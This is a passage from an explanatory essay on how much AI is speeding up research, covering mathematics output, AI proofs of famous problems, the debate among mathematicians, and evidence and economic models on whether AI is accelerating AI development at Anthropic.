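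Larger teams don't explain the rise in mathematics. The number of papers grew by 34% on a slightly different count, and the number of authors by only 17%. If one divides the credit as Brand did, the average author produced 0.63 papers in eight months of 2025 and 0.72 in the same months of 2026, an increase of 14%. The share of papers with a single author also rose. The number of people who posted at least ten papers increased from 107 to 289.

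So the total is no longer flat, at least for papers in one field, but it still measures only how much is produced. The archive had tightened its rules for new authors around the start of 2026 because it was receiving too many submissions that weren't science, which suggests that some of the growth is of little value.

### Anthropic's scenarios

The Anthropic team also estimated how much faster research could go if every scientist used AI wherever it can help. The estimates come from a model, not measurements, and the team presents them as scenarios rather than forecasts.

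| Scenario | Statistics and computer science | Laboratory fields |
|---|---|---|
| Present AI, used by everyone | about 2-fold | 1.4-fold in chemistry |
| AI does 75% of non-physical work | 7- to 8-fold | 2- to 3-fold |
| AI does all non-physical work | 15- to 16-fold | 3- to 4-fold |

The team assumes that a researcher costs $95 an hour and an AI agent $30, and that the agent does an hour of a researcher's work in 0.2 hours. That work therefore costs $6 instead of $95. The team estimates that current AI could do the work of 27–52% of research hours, depending on the field.

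A project that needs 100 hours costs $9,500 without AI. If AI does 52 of the hours, the cost falls to 48 × $95 + 52 × $6, or $4,872, so the same budget pays for 1.95 times as much research. If AI does 27 hours, the budget pays for 1.34 times as much. These results are close to the highest and lowest gains the team reports for present AI, 2.02 in statistics and 1.35 in the arts.

If AI does everything, the gain is 95/6, or about 16-fold. This figure doesn't measure how clever AI might become. It is the assumed price of people divided by that of AI, so it would double if AI's price halved.

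In fields such as chemistry and biomedicine, people have to do about 40% of the work with their hands. Jones's earlier formula, with θ at −1 and AI doing the other 60% for a sixteenth of the price, gives:

speed-up = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/√16)² = 3.3

The gain is smaller if laboratories can't hire more people for the physical work.

The first scenario describes what present AI could do, and actual use is well short of that. If AI had already doubled what statisticians and computer scientists produce, Brand should have seen the increase in the papers. Even in mathematics, where output rose suddenly in 2026, the increase per author was 14%. The model also equates research output with completed tasks, but a field that completes twice as many analyses won't necessarily learn twice as much.

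### Famous problems in mathematics

Solutions to well-known open problems in mathematics are better evidence of progress than a count of papers, because nobody had been able to solve those problems before. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) lists AI results that came in quick succession. In May 2026 an AI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. OpenAI announced ten further advances in August. An AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed in September, and in October OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 open problems.

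On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. People solved one of them in the next 26 years, whereas AI solved two, the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, in three months. That change is large enough to see without statistics. No earlier research tool, including the computer, did anything comparable for pure mathematics.

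Results on famous problems exaggerate the general speed-up, because companies choose these problems for publicity and announce their successes but not their failures. Schwartz (2026), a physicist, notes in *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post for Anthropic, that such feats often don't match academic scientists' own experience with the models. He made more progress by letting Claude look for problems that suited it, which led to a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude then found uses for the toolkit in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of these uses were correct but uninteresting at first, and experts in those fields had to point Claude towards questions they cared about.

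### Why mathematics came first

Mathematics has few slow steps, because almost all the work is thinking and a computer can check a formal proof. A biologist with a prediction about a protein still has to make the protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Peter Hall that laboratories can automate only a few kinds of experiment so far, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder.

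Quick checking also makes AI better at the subject. Developers improve AI through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts a task many times and is rewarded when it succeeds. This works best when a computer can tell at once whether an attempt succeeded. When Anthropic's team scored thousands of research tasks, the tasks that suited this kind of training were mostly the ones AI could do well, with a correlation of 0.78. For tasks that require physical work, the correlation was −0.57.

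If this explanation is right, AI should advance theoretical physics soon after mathematics, and there are signs that it has. The physicist and science writer Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to carry out a calculation in a simplified theory of particle physics that seemed out of reach because it needed so much computation. Claude did it within a month (von Hippel 2026, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*). Biology has nothing like this yet. AlphaFold predicted protein shapes on a huge scale, but it hasn't clearly sped up drug discovery.

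### Is solving problems the same as progress?

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists accepted that AI can now solve major open problems, but argued that AI companies' race to do so harms mathematics. They see solving problems as a way to reach understanding and a rough measure of it. A famous problem matters because people usually have to invent new ideas to solve it. Other mathematicians then discuss and simplify those ideas until students can learn them, which can take decades. The medalists warned that a rapid supply of true-or-false answers could destroy the conditions in which ideas develop, according to a report by the Chinese outlet Yicai, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告：AI与数学正在出现“严重错位”* (2026).

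The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agreed that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but said that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept proofs too long for any one of them to absorb, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages. Nguyen expects groups of people to work out what AI's proofs mean, as they do with difficult human proofs.

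The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives some support to both sides. Reading all 17 million lines at ten seconds each would take about 24 years of full-time work. Five days later there was a version with 76,000 lines, which would take about five weeks, so AI may also help people digest proofs. A shorter proof doesn't necessarily give people new ideas, though. Even if no one understands why the hypothesis is true, knowing that it is can be very useful, because mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming it, and all of these now hold without that assumption.

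The solved problems count as progress and not just production, but probably as less progress than if people had found the same solutions. How much less depends on whether anyone works to understand them. In a survey by Brandenberger and colleagues, 70% of the 268 graduate students and postdocs who responded said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. They were not a random sample, and nearly all of them replied before the 700 solutions came out in October. If they do leave, mathematics will have fewer people to learn from a much larger number of proofs. Students similarly stayed away from foliations after Thurston proved the main theorems.

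## Whether research on AI faces the same limits

Research on AI avoids most of the delays that hold back biology, because nearly all the work happens on computers, as it does in mathematics. A computer can check a proof, but the only sure way to test a new training method is to train a model with it, which takes expensive and scarce computing power. If experiments limit the pace of research, AI that writes code and proposes ideas will speed up AI research only a little, much as faster arithmetic sped up economics only a little.

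### Which steps wait for chips

Suppose a researcher at an AI company thinks that a model would learn better if its training data came in a different order. The researcher reads what others have tried, writes the code, trains a few small models with and without the change, and compares them. If the change helps, the researcher repeats the test on larger models. The company may then use the method to train its next main model, which can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. AI could do the mental work of reading, coding and comparing results in minutes, but the time needed for training would still depend on the chips.

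AI can already do all these steps on a small scale. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, though the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and people had picked the three papers from a larger number. Common failings included naive ideas and badly implemented experiments. An automated reviewer rated the papers higher when the system used newer models or more computing power.

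Faster coding can help even when experiments are slow. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) cites an Anthropic researcher who said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more with AI. But every extra experiment needs chips, so AI companies could end up with a backlog of untested ideas, like the one scientists in other fields describe.

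### Steady progress through a decade of better tools

AI researchers have also gained better tools. In 2012 a program called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the boom in deep learning, the kind of AI that uses large neural networks. At the time, researchers often had to write their own code to run a network on graphics chips. Within about five years, free libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch let them describe a network in a few lines. They also posted papers online months before publication, often with the code, so that others could build on a result within days. Each year, a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before.

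If these tools made research much faster, algorithmic progress should have accelerated. Researchers measure this progress by how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match AlexNet fell about threefold a year, and that language models improved at a similar rate. At that pace, a result that requires $1 million of computing today would cost about $12,000 four years later, even if chips didn't get cheaper. Most of the improvement came from many small changes rather than breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

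The pace was roughly steady for a decade, with no obvious jump after the libraries arrived. A newer estimate, based on many benchmarks, is about sixfold a year. It may be higher because progress has sped up, or because it uses a different method and covers more recent models.

Steady progress took rapidly growing inputs. The computing power used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold each year. Suppose that computing power for experiments grew as fast, that research staff grew by half each year (a guess), and that the two matter equally. Research input would then have grown by a factor of √(4 × 1.5), or about 2.4, each year. Since algorithms kept improving at the same rate, research productivity would have fallen by more than half every year.

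This decline is much steeper than the one for computer chips, but algorithms also improved much faster than chips. In the growth equation used earlier, these figures give a β (the rate at which research gets harder) of ln 2.4 / ln 3, or about 0.8, so each 1% improvement in algorithms made the next about 0.8% harder. If algorithms improve sixfold a year instead, β is about 0.5. Both values are above the 0.2 for chips and far below the 3 or more for the whole economy.

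This record shows that a field can replace most of its tools within a few years without visibly speeding up, even when nearly all of its work is digital. Like the economy's record, it doesn't show that the tools were useless.

### Whether more thinking can replace more chips

If AI made a company's researchers a hundred times as productive overnight, the company would still have the same number of chips. Some people think the researchers would use the chips much better, by designing experiments more carefully, discarding weak ideas early and testing the rest on small models. Others think researchers must eventually test their ideas in large experiments, so the supply of chips would soon limit progress again.

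Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used AI companies' spending to try to settle how well computing power can substitute for researchers. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Companies should therefore have shifted their spending towards computing if the two are good substitutes, and spent a smaller share of their money on it if they need both in fairly fixed proportions.

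The economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When computing gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use σ% more of it per employee. If σ is above 1, θ is above zero and labour can largely replace computing power. If σ is below 1, θ is below zero and a shortage of computing power limits progress, however much labour a company has.

Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers:

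| What researchers need besides labour | Estimated σ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| computing power | 2.58 | labour can replace it |
| experiments close in size to the best current model | −0.10, or about zero | labour can't replace them |

The answers differ because computing got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of computing halves but the best model needs ten times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs five times as much. Whitfill and Wu found that the price of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies devoted a growing share of their spending to them. People spend this way on things they can't do without, such as heating when fuel prices rise.

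The first estimate uses better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the best models should not have changed it. The second relies on the very rough assumption that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on computing for research as for training, which is the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu warn that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong, so the study doesn't show which side is right.

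Much depends on how well small experiments predict how large models will behave. If researchers can learn as much from a model a thousandth the size, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute they would have used for one. Researchers already do this to some extent, so AI would ease the bottleneck only if it kept getting better at learning from smaller or fewer experiments.

### Developers who thought they were faster

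The most direct way to measure how AI affects researchers' work is to let some use it and not others. METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran such a trial with experienced open-source programmers between February and June 2025. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. They took 20% longer when they could (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*), although they believed that AI had made them faster.

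The trial is no longer much evidence of what AI can do, because the tools have improved so much since then. But it is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up, and most of the evidence from AI companies depends on those estimates.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expected AI to help them most were presumably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the benefit. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Becker and colleagues concluded that the results were unreliable.

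One way around this problem is to give every participant AI but vary the model. METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to do as well as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is a large gain between two models released in the same year, but it comes from a single task whose result is easy to measure.

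Other methods give higher and less certain figures. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code and asked an AI to estimate how long each task would have taken without it. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures cover only tasks that people chose to do with AI, so the gain across all their work must be smaller. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) thought AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

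Companies can also count what their staff produce. At Anthropic, staff added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from this that researchers were more than twice as productive overall. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

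### Whether Anthropic's models are improving faster

A company can write far more code without building better models any faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives the strongest evidence that one company is building them faster. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

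The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before October 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger than it is.

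METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the increase. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and says other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic thought hiring was the largest factor. Readers can't check METR's reasoning on this point, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

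The result surprised some experts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

Anthropic gave a similar estimate in a public report in August, saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, but by less than a factor of two. A private version of the report put the best estimate just below two, and METR calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, according to Brinsa.

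Scores for unreleased Anthropic models newer than its Mythos model make a lasting acceleration more likely. Mowshowitz notes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise rose at the old rate.

Even if the acceleration in benchmark scores lasts, the scores may overstate how much more useful the models are for open-ended research. Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that top its index, met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

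### How a twelvefold gain can become a twofold one

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They answered with emoji in a chat program, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Staff could be working 12 times faster while models improve only twice as fast, because researchers' work is only one of the things that make models better.

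Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive AI researchers have become. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally and the number of chips available for experiments is unchanged, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of researchers' output. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused, Cotra estimates that researchers must have become four to nine times as productive.

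They would need to keep getting more productive to maintain that pace, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore thinks the necessary gain is now closer to tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty. The poll result is close to that, but the estimate depends on the model of how labour and chips combine. Under Amdahl's law, if experiments take half the time and don't get any faster, making the other half 12 times faster makes the whole only 1.85 times faster, which is less than Cotra's calculation requires. So if the staff are right about their own speed, and AI caused most of the acceleration, bottlenecks in AI research are weaker than Amdahl's law implies. If the staff overestimate their speed, as METR's programmers did, the figures agree less closely.

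### When a tool improves itself

The product of AI research is also one of its tools. By contrast, a biologist who discovers bacteria with a microscope doesn't make the microscope any better. Whitfill and Wu mention that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. Chip design has a similar loop, but each round requires new factories and machines, whereas a company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already has.

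*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists several reasons why a loop in which AI improves AI could weaken. AI may be able to do only part of the research, leaving people as the bottleneck, or companies may run short of data or of computing power for experiments, training or running the AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that makes AI cheaper to run from progress that reduces the share of tasks only people can do. If some tasks still need people, cheaper AI alone soon stops speeding up research.

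Even an AI that could completely replace human researchers might not make progress accelerate if the number of chips stayed fixed. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but the next improvement is also harder to find. Progress accelerates only if the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty.

Whitfill and Wu derive the exact condition for each case, shown in the table in terms of β and λ from the growth equation. The last column assumes that λ is 1 (no duplicated work), β is 0.8 and the first doubling in efficiency takes six months.

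| Can AI labour replace computing power for experiments? | Progress accelerates if | Months for each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, easily (σ above 1) | β is less than λ | 6, 5.2, 4.5, … |
| Partly (σ = 1, both matter equally) | β is less than λ/2 | 6, 7.4, 9.1, … |
| Not at all (σ = 0) | β is less than 0 | 6, 10.4, 18.2, … |

In the first row, each doubling comes sooner than the last, so growth explodes. In the other two, rising difficulty prevents this. The condition in the last row is almost impossible to meet, because a negative β would mean that research gets easier as algorithms improve, so even a fixed number of human researchers could make progress explode.

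The middle row is a borderline case. If β is 0.5, as the newer estimate of algorithmic progress implies, every doubling takes six months. But β is uncertain because it depends on a guess about how fast research staff grew. Any duplicated work among millions of AI researchers would also make acceleration harder.

Even if rising difficulty proved the stronger effect, AI could still make progress much faster, because companies keep buying chips. If computing power continued to grow fourfold a year, the added chips would run more experiments and more AI researchers. In the middle row, where β is 0.8, algorithmic progress would then settle at about four times its old pace. It would stay there only as long as computing power kept growing that fast.

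Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. METR saw unpublished internal forecasts and details about bottlenecks, so its finding is better evidence than a model with guessed values. But AI at Anthropic still mostly helps people do research rather than doing the most important parts alone, so the company has not yet tested what happens when chips are the only thing in short supply.
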